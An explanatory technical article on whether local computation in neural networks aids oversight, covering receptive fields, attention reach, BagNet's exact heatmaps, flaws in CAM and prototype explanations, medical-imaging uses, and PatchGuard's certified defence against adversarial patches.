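# Does local computation make neural networks easier to oversee?

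## What local computation is and why it might help an overseer

A neural network computes locally when it processes each part of its input at a matching place inside the network. Each layer of a network produces a large set of numbers called activations, and in many networks these are laid out like the input. An image classifier holds one list of numbers for each patch of the picture, a language model holds one for each word or word fragment, and a chess program may hold one for each square. If the list at the top left mostly describes the top left of the picture, someone who wants to know how the network processed that corner can examine that list. They have to search for the information if the network has moved it elsewhere or spread it thinly over hundreds of places.

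Local computation matters for oversight because nobody writes a network's rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the outputs are good, and the finished weights come without an explanation. An overseer, whether a person or a monitoring program, has to work out what the network is doing from its inputs, outputs and activations. Locality might make that easier, but it might also make the network perform worse, since many tasks require combining information from different places.

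### How information moves between positions

A position is one place in the layout, such as an image patch, a board square or a token. Tokens are the units of input to a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A token is usually a word fragment or an image patch, and each has its own column of activations through the layers. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) draw a language model as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers up the other. Each activation in the bottom row depends only on its own token. Any information a higher cell holds about another token must have moved across columns at a layer in between.

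Image networks usually combine information from different positions by convolution. A small table of weights, called the kernel, slides over the grid, and the new activation at each stop is a weighted sum of the old activations under the kernel. With a 3×3 kernel, each new activation therefore depends only on the old activations at its own position and the eight around it. The stride is how far the kernel moves at each step. With a stride of 2, it skips every other position, so the next grid has half as many positions along each side.

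Transformers use attention instead. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Learned weights turn the activation at each position into three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V stack these vectors for all positions. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a match score, and dividing by the square root of the key length d_k keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each position receives the weighted average of all the values. The other half of a transformer layer, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. In a language model, a mask blocks each position from using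 later tokens, so information flows only forward through the text.

A layer runs several such operations side by side, known as attention heads. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe a head's basic action as moving information from one token's column into another's. They believe that part of a column is often reserved for information about other tokens.

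### Receptive fields, on paper and in practice

The receptive field of an activation is the part of the input that can affect it. For convolutions it follows from the kernel sizes and strides alone. *Distill*, an online journal, carried the derivation in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Counted upwards from the input along one side of the image, the formula amounts to

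$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i,\qquad r_0=1$$

where r is the width of the receptive field after layer l, k the kernel size and s the stride. Each new kernel takes in k − 1 extra positions of the layer below, and each step between those positions covers as many pixels as the earlier strides multiply out to. Three 3×3 convolutions of stride 1 give 3, then 5, then 7 pixels. Change the first stride to 2 and the widths become 3, 7 and 11.

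Attention has no such slow growth, because one layer can connect any position with the whole context. A stack of width-3 convolutions would need about 5,000 layers before any single activation could depend on both ends of a 10,000-token text.

Engineers can limit attention to a window of the last W tokens, which saves memory. Each layer can then move information forward at most W − 1 tokens, and L layers can move it at most L(W − 1) tokens. Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026, repeats a pattern of three layers with 2,048-token windows and one layer with full attention. The three windowed layers can move information at most 6,141 tokens, but the fourth removes this limit because it attends to all earlier tokens.

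These widths are upper limits, and the influence of pixels inside them is very uneven. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much an output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre matter far more because more paths lead from them to the output. With three width-3 layers in one dimension, the seven inputs have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has one. As layers are added, the pattern approaches a Gaussian whose width grows with the square root of the depth. The theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the depth, so the fraction of its width that has substantial influence shrinks as one over the square root of the depth.

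The proof needs simplifying assumptions, but its result roughly holds in trained networks. Luo and colleagues studied a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and nearly 150 after. The increase suggests that using more context helped with the task.

Windowed attention behaves similarly. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the effective reach at about the window size, W, regardless of depth. Each averaging step dilutes information, and each layer adds to the existing activation instead of replacing it, which favours the information already at that position. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) also describes an effective receptive field that grows much more slowly than the nominal one and is weighted towards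 recent tokens.

For an overseer, though, average influence is a poor guide to what one particular item can do. DeLise and Cromelin planted a secret code in a text, let models keep stored activations for only the latest 512 tokens, and asked for the code after its own activations had been dropped. Guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. Just after the code's activations were dropped, Muse Glimmer scored 100%, Mistral 7B, an older model with windowed attention, scored 97%, and the smallest model tested scored 32%. In the hardest setting, the instruction that identified the code came at least 512 tokens before it, and the code's own activations had also been dropped. Glimmer still averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%. Some later position must have held information from an earlier one, but the experiments do not show which position it was.

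A receptive field can even be wrong as an upper limit on how much of the input a network uses at each position. Most networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their mean and spread. If such a layer takes its mean over the whole sequence, every position receives a summary of the whole input, bypassing the convolutions. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) trained a network with a receptive field of 9 positions to label sequences 4,096 positions long, in which labels rarely changed. Tian's conservative upper bound on accuracy with nine positions of context is 0.548. The network reached 0.967, compared with an optimum of 0.976 for the whole sequence.

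The leak is easy to miss when perturbing positions one at a time. In a typical layer of this kind, any one distant position has about 0.00003 times the influence that a position has on itself, but the combined influence of the distant positions matches it. Transformers normally avoid the leak by computing these statistics within each position. Batch normalisation also avoids it once training is over, because it then uses fixed constants. The normalisation layers are therefore worth reading before anyone trusts a claim of limited reach.

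### Three properties that share the word "local"

People use "local" to describe three different properties of a network, and they often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

Local dependence is a property of the architecture. Only nearby input can affect an activation, because no path connects it to the rest of the input, but this does not determine what the activation describes. For example, a convolution of width 3 with weights 1, 0, 0 copies the value at each position's left neighbour. After three such layers, position 10 holds the value of pixel 7, so its activation does not describe pixel 10 even though the dependence is strictly local. If each layer also scrambles its channels (the separate numbers held at a position), no identifiable part of the network has a distinct function.

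Local content means that an activation mostly describes its own position, whether or not the architecture forces it to. A transformer with full attention could learn to give nearly all of each position's attention weight to that position itself. Anything in the context could still affect any activation, but the activations at each position would mostly describe that position's token. The processing there could still be tangled. In a milder example from practice, Luo and colleagues trained an image classifier whose theoretical receptive field, 74 pixels wide, was larger than its 32-pixel images, but the effective receptive field still did not fill the image. They infer that much local information survives many layers of convolution.

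A network is modular with respect to some function if a known, separable group of units or weights carries it out. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers are an example. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it, so a model that has seen "Mrs Dalloway" once can complete "Mrs" the next time. Researchers can identify the head and switch it off. But its function is to copy information from distant positions, so what it writes at one position describes another.

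### What overseers do, and with which tools

Research on locality repeatedly addresses three of the many tasks in oversight. Attribution identifies which parts of the input or of the model caused an output. For example, it might show whether a classifier labelled a photograph "ambulance" because of the vehicle or because of the hospital behind it. Anomaly detection flags inputs or internal states that differ from those known to be normal, such as a scratched casting on a production line. Auditing, the broadest of the three, examines a model to find out what it has learned, what it plans to do or what its goals are.

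The simplest tool is the heatmap, which colours each position by some score. Readers assume that the score at a position describes that position. Local dependence guarantees this to within the width of the receptive field, and local content makes it roughly true without a guarantee. Where neither holds, a bright spot may mark where information ended up rather than where it came from. Position-by-position anomaly detection has the same weakness, because a defect can raise the score of a defect-free patch or fail to raise the score of the patch that contains it.

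A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Given an activation vector x, it computes w·x + b and classifies the property as present if the result is above zero. Researchers fit w and b to examples where they already know the answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene on the activations. In an ablation, they remove or zero part of the activations and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, a model might be given "the key is in the drawer" in one run and "the key is in the box" in the other. Researchers can test whether a single position carries the location by copying its activations across and checking whether the model's answer switches.

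Interventions can mislead as well. Tian removed the blocks that widen the receptive field from trained networks and compared the loss in accuracy with that of networks trained without those blocks. Removal overstated the blocks' contribution 8.3-fold on simulated genomes and 16.1-fold on real ones. The blocks also contained some of the normalisation layers that carry information across the whole sequence, so the measured loss included the effect of removing those layers.

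### The argument from simpler models

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, make the general case that locality makes models easier to understand. They use the word in another sense, calling a model localised if it avoids complicated interactions among many features unless those interactions clearly improve its predictions. Their main examples work on spreadsheet-like data, where the columns have no natural order, so "nearby" has no meaning.

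One example is the generalised additive model, which predicts by adding up a separate function of each feature:

$$y=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

In an additive model, the third feature contributes f₃(x₃), regardless of the other features' values. BagNets, which classify images by adding up evidence from small patches, have much the same form. Contributions can't be separated this way when features interact. Suppose y = x₁x₂ and both features equal 1. Setting either one to zero takes y from 1 to 0, so each seems to account for the entire output, and any division of the credit is a convention. The number of possible interaction terms also grows exponentially with the number of features.

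Their other example is decision trees. Each node of a tree tests a single feature against a threshold, so a person can trace a decision from root to leaf. Large ensembles of trees are harder to trace, but an algorithm called TreeSHAP can still divide their predictions among the features exactly and efficiently. For deep networks, this division has to be approximated. Seet and colleagues attribute the difference to entanglement. They add that networks in training tend to represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. They propose hardware with more capable nodes that communicate less, plus a penalty on complicated interactions.

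The paper argues by analogy and contains no experiment. Its step about trees also looks shaky. TreeSHAP is exact even for a path that tests six features in turn, which is a six-way interaction, so the exactness probably owes more to the form of a tree than to an absence of entanglement. Seet and colleagues also accept that trees do not outperform networks on images and language, where most of the demand for oversight lies. The closest they come to evidence from neural networks is brain-inspired modular training, which penalises connections between distant neurons, and they note that it has worked only on small tasks. The hypothesis is still reasonable, but testing it requires networks that perform practical tasks and a measure of both how much the overseer gains and how much performance the network loses.

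### Tasks that need information to travel

There is reason to expect a loss from local computation, because some questions are about relations between places, and working on each place separately cannot answer them. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which cannot move information between tokens. The best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

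For vision, Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Sketch*, turned the same thought into a measurement. They built on a problem that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert posed in 1969 to expose the limits of early neural networks: is a drawn figure in one piece? In their version a picture shows 2n dots and 2n lines, which form either one large loop or two loops of n dots each. Anyone who sees the connections of only n − 1 dots has no information about which it is. Lotfi and colleagues define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number k of image patches for which

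$$I(X_{i_1},\dots,X_{i_k};Y)\geq\alpha$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the patches X reduce uncertainty about the answer Y, and α is a chosen threshold. Recognising a cat has a low degree, because a single patch showing whiskers already reduces that uncertainty a lot.

They then hid random patches from a vision transformer during both training and testing. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the model still performed well with 90% of each image hidden. On the loop task with 12 dots, it could not learn once 30% was missing. ImageNet is therefore a fairly easy test for a network restricted to local computation, and the same restriction could ruin its performance on a maze. The measure is also limited, because a low degree means only that a few patches are enough to beat guessing, and the remaining accuracy may still depend on the whole image.

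Lotfi and colleagues also made such tasks learnable by training models to draw intermediate pictures, colouring one dot, then the dots connected to it, and so on until a whole loop is filled in. In the variant that generalised best, the model produces each picture from the previous one alone. They built it for accuracy, not oversight, but it makes the two goals less opposed, because information still crosses the whole image but does so in short steps, through pictures that a person can look at.

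## An image classifier that adds up evidence from small patches

The masking test by Lotfi and colleagues suggests that ImageNet rarely requires a network to relate distant parts of an image. An earlier paper, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019), introduced BagNet, a network that cannot relate them at all because it scores each small patch separately and averages the scores.

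The name comes from the bag of words, an old way of sorting documents by counting how often each word occurs and ignoring the order. The version for images counts small visual features and ignores where they are. Before deep learning, such models had the right label among their five best guesses for up to 75% of ImageNet images, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

BagNet starts from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, and replaces most of its 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which mix the channels at one position without using neighbouring positions. According to *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses a BagNet to diagnose a muscle disease, each of the network's four stages keeps a 3×3 convolution only in its first block, and a 1×1 and a 3×3 convolution replace the 7×7 convolution at the start. That leaves five 3×3 convolutions.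 Since each of the first three stages halves the grid, the receptive field grows from 3 pixels to 5, 9, 17 and 33. Replacing the last 3×3 convolution with a 1×1 reduces the field to 17 pixels, and replacing the last two reduces it to 9. Brendel and Bethge tested these three sizes as BagNet-33, BagNet-17 and BagNet-9.

BagNet turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, which a linear classifier converts into one score per class, called a logit. The network averages each class's logits over all patches, and a softmax turns the averages into probabilities. For a 224-pixel image, BagNet-33 uses about 24 × 24 overlapping patches, spaced 8 pixels apart.

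### Why the heatmap is exact

In symbols, the logit for class c on image x is

$$\ell_c(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\left(w_c\cdot h_p+b_c\right)$$

where h_p is the list of numbers for patch p, w_c and b_c are the classifier's weights and constant for class c, and N is the number of patches. The heatmap for class c shows the N terms in brackets. Their average is the logit, so the map leaves nothing out. An ordinary heatmap method has to estimate each region's contribution after the fact.

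The map also has to assign evidence to the right pixels. This depends on the narrow receptive field, which ensures that h_p can change only if something inside patch p changes. BagNet uses batch normalisation, so the leak that Tian found does not occur in the trained network.

Suppose an image has just three patches that do not overlap, and the classifier chooses between "ambulance" and "minibus". The logits below are invented.

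| Patch | Ambulance | Minibus |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light | 9 | 0 |
| Side windows | 0 | 3 |
| Red cross | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 |

The softmax gives "ambulance" a probability of 95%. If a patch painted grey scores 0 for both classes, covering the light lowers the ambulance logit from 4 to 1, and covering the cross lowers it from 4 to 3. Covering both lowers it to 0, a loss of 4, which is the sum of the separate losses of 3 and 1. The patch scores therefore account exactly for the logit but not for the probability, which falls to 50%, 88% and 27% in the three cases. The separate drops in probability add up to about 52 percentage points, while the joint drop is 68.

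Brendel and Bethge state the rule for any set of changes δ_i to an image:

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

The effects of separate changes to an image add up when the changes are more than q pixels apart, where q is the width of a patch. Closer changes can fall in the same patch, and within a patch the network's computation is as hard to separate into parts as any other network's. Patches overlap, so in BagNet-33 each pixel away from the image's edges belongs to between 16 and 25 of them. The heatmap gives the exact contribution of each patch, but not of each pixel.

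### What the restriction cost

BagNet-33 reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the boom in deep learning for images. VGG-16, a plain convolutional network from 2014, scored 90.1% in Brendel and Bethge's tests. ResNet-50, the network BagNet-33 was adapted from, scores about 93%, so BagNet-33 left the right label out of its top five guesses nearly twice as often. The best ImageNet models have since passed 90% accuracy with a single guess, which is higher than BagNet-33's accuracy with five guesses.

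BagNet was also slower than ResNet-50, processing around 155 images a second against 570, because it keeps a finer grid through its layers. Designers who want accuracy have mostly built networks that combine information from larger areas of the image. *UniConvNet* (2025), for example, describes a convolutional network built to widen the effective receptive field.

An accuracy of 87.6% is remarkably high for a network that ignores spatial arrangement at scales larger than 33 pixels, but how much accuracy is lost by ignoring it depends on the task.

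### What the heatmaps exposed

To find out what BagNet had learned about a class, Brendel and Bethge ran it over all the validation images and collected the patches with the highest logits for that class. They looked separately at patches from images of the class and at patches from other images, where a high logit for the class can cause errors.

BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers often pose holding a tench, so fingers predict the label well. The network identified book jackets mainly by the text on them and confused them with T-shirts and websites. It relied on the transition from suit to neck to identify grooms. In one photograph, it mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the most influential patches showed the green edges of sliced cucumber. An auditor could use findings like these to predict failures. For example,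 a fish classifier that relies on fingers will probably fail on fish in water.

VGG-16 made the same mistake with the cleaver, so BagNet's heatmaps might also describe other networks. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking the 100 squares of 8×8 pixels ranked most important by a heatmap, about an eighth of the image, and recording how much probability the other network still gave to its leading class. A lower probability means that the masked squares mattered more to that network. Of the four standard attribution methods tested, DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network, did best throughout.

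| Network under test | DeepLIFT | BagNet-17 map | BagNet-33 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

The BagNet maps outperformed DeepLIFT's in every case but one, even though DeepLIFT had full access to the network under test and the BagNet maps came from a different network. BagNet-17's maps also outperformed BagNet-33's throughout, although BagNet-33 is the more accurate classifier.

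The result shows that these networks depend on many of the same parts of an image, but not that they add up the evidence in the same way. A second test suggests that the deeper ones don't. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each image in separated squares, then compared the effect of masking all the squares together with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. Image parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little in VGG-16, but they interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks. VGG-16 also kept 79.4% top-5 accuracy on images scrambled into textures, which people find much harder to recognise. BagNet is therefore a fair stand-in for VGG-16, but a worse one for the stronger networks that an overseer is more likely to face.

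### When each cell depends on the whole image

Many ordinary networks end with the same arithmetic as BagNet. ResNet-50 averages its last grid of activations over all positions and applies a linear classifier, so its logit is also an exact sum over grid cells. A class activation map, or CAM, displays the terms of that sum, stretched to the size of the image. But a cell in ResNet-50 can depend on pixels anywhere in the image, so its position in the grid doesn't show where the evidence came from.

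*FAME* (2026) shows the drift in face recognition networks. In a 34-layer network, each cell draws on a fairly fixed area of the face. In the 50-layer and 101-layer versions, cells at the top of the grid gather information from the centre of the face, so a bright cell over the forehead may reflect the nose. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that explanation methods based on late activations located the relevant part of the input worse than chance on all five models tested.

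Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, made the error measurable by building a network whose output provably does not depend on part of its input. In a variant of VGG-16, they fixed the weights connecting the lower rows of its last grid to the classifier at zero, so that nothing in the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could affect the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 90.4% without this change. They gave it images with two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in those bottom rows.

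Grad-CAM, a popular extension of CAM, still highlighted the dead zone. The norm of its map there averaged 22.7% of the norm of the whole map. For other variants, the figure ranged from 19.9% to 51.7%. This happens because of how these methods weight the channels. Grad-CAM computes one weight per channel, averaged over the grid, and applies it everywhere, including places that the classifier doesn't use.

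HiResCAM, which uses a separate weight at each position, scored zero, but it had the opposite fault. Its map was blank over 61% of the image, although the network ignored only 24%. The classifier used only cells in the top five of 14 rows, but those cells drew on pixels much further down, so stretching the grid over the image put all of their evidence at the top. Better weights fixed the first error but not the second, which comes from the receptive field.

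Prototype networks have the same problem, and it matters more for them because their main appeal is a built-in explanation. ProtoPNet, the original from 2019, learns a set of typical object parts, such as the head of a blue jay. It compares each cell of its last grid with each prototype, keeps the best match for each prototype, and combines these matches into class scores. The user sees a box around the matching part of the image and the claim "this looks like that".

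*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) points out that in most of these networks every cell depends on the entire image. It also argues against stretching the grid. If a network flipped its grid along the diagonal before the comparison, the matches and the prediction would stay the same, but every box would move.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), Sacha, Jura and colleagues measured how much the pixels outside the box matter. They used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each test image, they took the prototype with the strongest match and altered only pixels outside its box, in small steps chosen to weaken the match. If the box were a full explanation, the match would not change. In ProtoPNet, the match fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell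 from 76.4% to 68.2%.

They also found a remedy that doesn't change the architecture. During training they hid random rectangles of the image and penalised the network if a prototype's match changed when everything outside its box was removed. The match then fell by only 1.7% under attack, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 76.5%. Training took about 40% longer on average because of the extra pass. In the terms used earlier, the result is local content without local dependence. The remedy barely reduces accuracy, but the evidence that it works is that one kind of attack failed, and a stronger attack might succeed.

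Carmichael and colleagues chose local dependence, so their PixPNet takes its cells from an earlier layer and draws each box to match the cell's true receptive field. Accuracy on the birds was 81.8% when the average cell depended on the whole image, 79.8% when it depended on about half, and 75.3% when it depended on about a tenth. But these versions use different underlying networks, which can matter more than the receptive field. At about 15% of the image, a version built on VGG-16 scored 76.4% and one built on ResNet-18 scored 57.2%. The 6.5-point drop from the whole image to a tenth is therefore at best a rough estimate of how much locality reduces accuracy.

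### Where the evidence lies and what it is

A bright patch in a BagNet heatmap shows where the evidence came from, but a person still has to work out what the evidence was. The patches for tench, for example, contained both fingers and a greenish background. Brendel and Bethge understood them only after looking at more photographs of tench and noticing how people hold the fish.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the location of evidence indicates its meaning. A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people can name, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the class from these scores. A doctor or birdwatcher can inspect and correct the scores, provided that the score for "curved beak" reflects the beak. Saralajew and colleagues trained such models with 112 bird concepts on ResNet-50 and the three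 BagNets, taking each concept's score from the single best-matching position. They then tried to predict the species from the concept scores alone.

| Underlying network | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the fall in species accuracy from 72% to 43% may be a gain for the overseer. When Saralajew and colleagues predicted species from the human annotations of each photograph, they reached only 37.5%, so ResNet-50's scores carried a lot of information about the species that the named concepts don't explain. The fall in concept accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the training labels give every image of a species the same concepts, whether or not they are visible. These labels match the annotations of individual images only about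 82% of the time, so a model can score 95.8% only by guessing at features it has no direct evidence for.

Small patches did not ensure that the model detected each concept from the matching part of the bird, though. With BagNet-33, each score traces back to one 33-pixel patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that patch lay near the right part. It did for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts. The model mostly identified the species from the head and inferred the body, wing and tail concepts from that. Training on the annotations of individual images changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, which suggests that the labels caused much of the problem.

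A more basic limit is that BagNet cannot use shape or arrangement beyond the width of a patch. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. BagNet averages the evidence from its patches, so their arrangement doesn't affect the result, and a heatmap of that evidence cannot show how they relate to each other. If the right answer depends on such a relation, the heatmap will still show exactly how the model reached its answer, but that answer may well be wrong.

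### Successors in medical imaging

Diseases that show up as small spots suit BagNet well. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina of people with diabetes, and its early signs include tiny bulges in blood vessels and small bleeds. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet with 33-pixel patches to detect it. They added a penalty on the total size of the heatmap's values:

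$$L=\text{CE}+\lambda\sum_{i,j,c}|A^{c}_{ij}|$$

Here CE is the usual classification loss, A is the heatmap value at row i and column j for class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most heatmap values to zero, so that a few patches determine the classification.

The model reached an accuracy of 90.6%, comparable to an ordinary ResNet-50. On 65 images where ophthalmologists had marked the lesions, 96% of the regions the model highlighted contained one. Six ophthalmologists then graded images with and without the model's help. Djoumessi and colleagues report that it improved diagnostic accuracy for mild disease by 17.5% and cut screening time by about 25%. This is the most direct evidence that exact heatmaps help people, but the study used only 60 images per task, and three of the six ophthalmologists were co-authors.

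The 96% figure also needs careful interpretation. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared several kinds of heatmap with a causal map, made by covering each cell of a 16×16 grid and recording the change in the classifier's score. PACE, which the study describes as a localizer and not an explanation, matched the causal map less well than class activation maps did on all three networks. Overlap with a lesion is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap describes the model. BagNet's map describes the model by construction, so its overlap with lesions can instead be used to check whether the model relies on medically relevant evidence, which is more useful to know.

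Relying on small patches lowers accuracy again when lesions are larger. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (2025), Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens graded both diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, a retinal disease whose lesions tend to be larger. They also built a hybrid model that passes BagNet's grid through windowed attention before computing the heatmap.

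| Model | Macular degeneration | Diabetic retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 85.7% |
| BagNet-33 | 74.5% | 85.9% |
| BagNet-33 with attention | 76.8% | 86.0% |
| The same, with a sparse heatmap | 77.3% | 85.3% |

BagNet lost nothing on retinopathy and 3.7 points on macular degeneration. Adding attention recovered most of that loss, but it also mixed information across windows ten cells wide before the model computed its evidence. If the cells lie 8 pixels apart, as in the screening model, one window spans 105 pixels, so a value in the heatmap can depend on pixels well outside its 33-pixel patch. The sparse hybrid still highlighted retinopathy lesions more precisely than the plain BagNet did. As with the retrained prototype networks, the map looks well aligned in tests, but the architecture no longer guarantees that alignment.

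*Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) uses an ordinary network instead of one restricted to small patches. It replaces the network's final classifier with a 1×1 convolution that produces a heatmap for each class, then averages each heatmap to get the class's logit. With this change, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 89.9% on retinal photographs and fell from 95.3% to 94.2% on chest X-rays. A large change would be surprising, because averaging before or after a linear classifier gives the same logit. Training can also penalise the heatmaps directly to make them sparse, which is useful. But each cell still has ResNet-50's receptive field, which is nominally 427 pixels wide, so a heatmap gives the exact contribution of each cell but not of each pixel.

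B-cos networks instead change the layers so that each one measures how well its input aligns with its weights. The network then has a built-in map of how much each part of the image contributes to each class. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) report diagnostic performance competitive with leading networks. They judged the standard version's maps unsuitable for clinical use because of severe grid-like artefacts, and added smoothing steps to the network to reduce them.

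## Limiting how far a tampered image patch can reach

A narrow receptive field also limits the damage someone can do by altering part of an image. A small printed sticker on a traffic sign can make a classifier misread the sign. Early defences looked for suspicious regions and smoothed or removed them, but attackers who knew how a defence worked could get round it. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) instead used BagNet to prove, for many images, that no patch up to a given size would change the classifier's answer, whatever the patch contained and wherever the attacker put it.

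Such a proof is relevant to attribution because it shows that the answer does not depend on any one small region. It is also stronger than the evidence for the retrained prototype networks, which came from only one kind of attack.

### Counting the cells a patch can change

The proof starts by counting how many cells of the network's last grid a tampered patch can affect. Along one side of the image, let the cells lie s pixels apart, and let cell i depend on the r pixels from is to is + r − 1. A tampered patch of width p covers the pixels from a to a + p − 1. The patch can affect cell i only if the two stretches overlap, which requires

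$$a-r+1\;\leq\; i s\;\leq\; a+p-1$$

This range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, and only multiples of s count. The number of affected cells per side is therefore at most

$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

A square patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a 224-pixel-square image. Each output cell in BagNet-17 depends on a region 17 pixels wide, and neighboring cells' regions are 8 pixels apart, so the patch can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 cells per side. That is 36 of the 676 cells in the 26 × 26 grid, or about 5%. In BagNet-33, the patch can affect at most 8 cells per side, which is 64 of 576 cells, or about 11%.

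ResNet-50 has a stride of 32 and a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Xiang and colleagues give its receptive field as 483 pixels (a common newer variant has 427). With 483 pixels, the formula gives an upper limit of 17 affected cells per side, which is more than the grid contains, so it doesn't show that any cell is safe from the patch.

In one attack on ResNet-50, patches covering 3% of the pixels made the network misclassify 99.9% of the ImageNet images, but the share of cells favouring a wrong class rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%. Many cells barely reacted because, as Luo and colleagues found, most cells give little weight to the edges of their receptive fields. The cells that did react produced such large scores for the wrong class that they dominated the average.

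A narrow receptive field is not enough for a guarantee, because BagNet averages its cells too, and one cell with an enormous score can outweigh the other 675. The count of cells a patch can affect holds only if the receptive field is a strict limit. If a normalisation layer leaked information in the way Tian described, a patch could slightly change every cell and the proof would fail.

### Removing the strongest evidence

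PatchGuard replaces the average with a procedure called robust masking. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero and slides a window of w × w cells over the grid to find the position with the most evidence for that class. It then removes the evidence in that window and adds up the rest. PatchGuard predicts the class with the largest remaining total.

Let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside the tampered window and e the evidence that the attacker creates inside it. The defence removes the strongest window, which holds some amount e′. Since the tampered window is one of the candidates, e′ is at least as large as e, and so

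$$t+e-e'\leq t$$

Tampering can therefore never raise the evidence for a wrong class above what the untouched part of the image already provided. The defence removes the attacker's evidence if there is enough of it to stand out, and otherwise removes at least as much from somewhere else.

The attacker can also erase evidence for the correct class. Because the defence sets negative scores to zero, the attacker can at most reduce that evidence to zero inside the tampered window. The defence then lowers the class's score further by removing its strongest remaining window. To certify an image, Xiang and colleagues try every possible tampered window and check that the correct class's lowest resulting score is still higher than every rival's t.

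Here is an invented example with a row of five cells, in which the attacker controls one.

| Class | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Minibus | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the attacker takes over cell 1, lowers "ambulance" to 0 there and raises "minibus" to 100. Without masking, the totals become 14 for "ambulance" and 104 for "minibus", so an averaging network classifies the image as "minibus". Robust masking removes the 100 from "minibus", leaving 4, and a 5 from "ambulance", leaving 9. A more cautious attacker might raise "minibus" only to 2, but masking then removes one of the 2s and again leaves 4. Whichever cell the attacker chooses, "ambulance" keeps at least 9 and "minibus" at most 5, so the image is certified.

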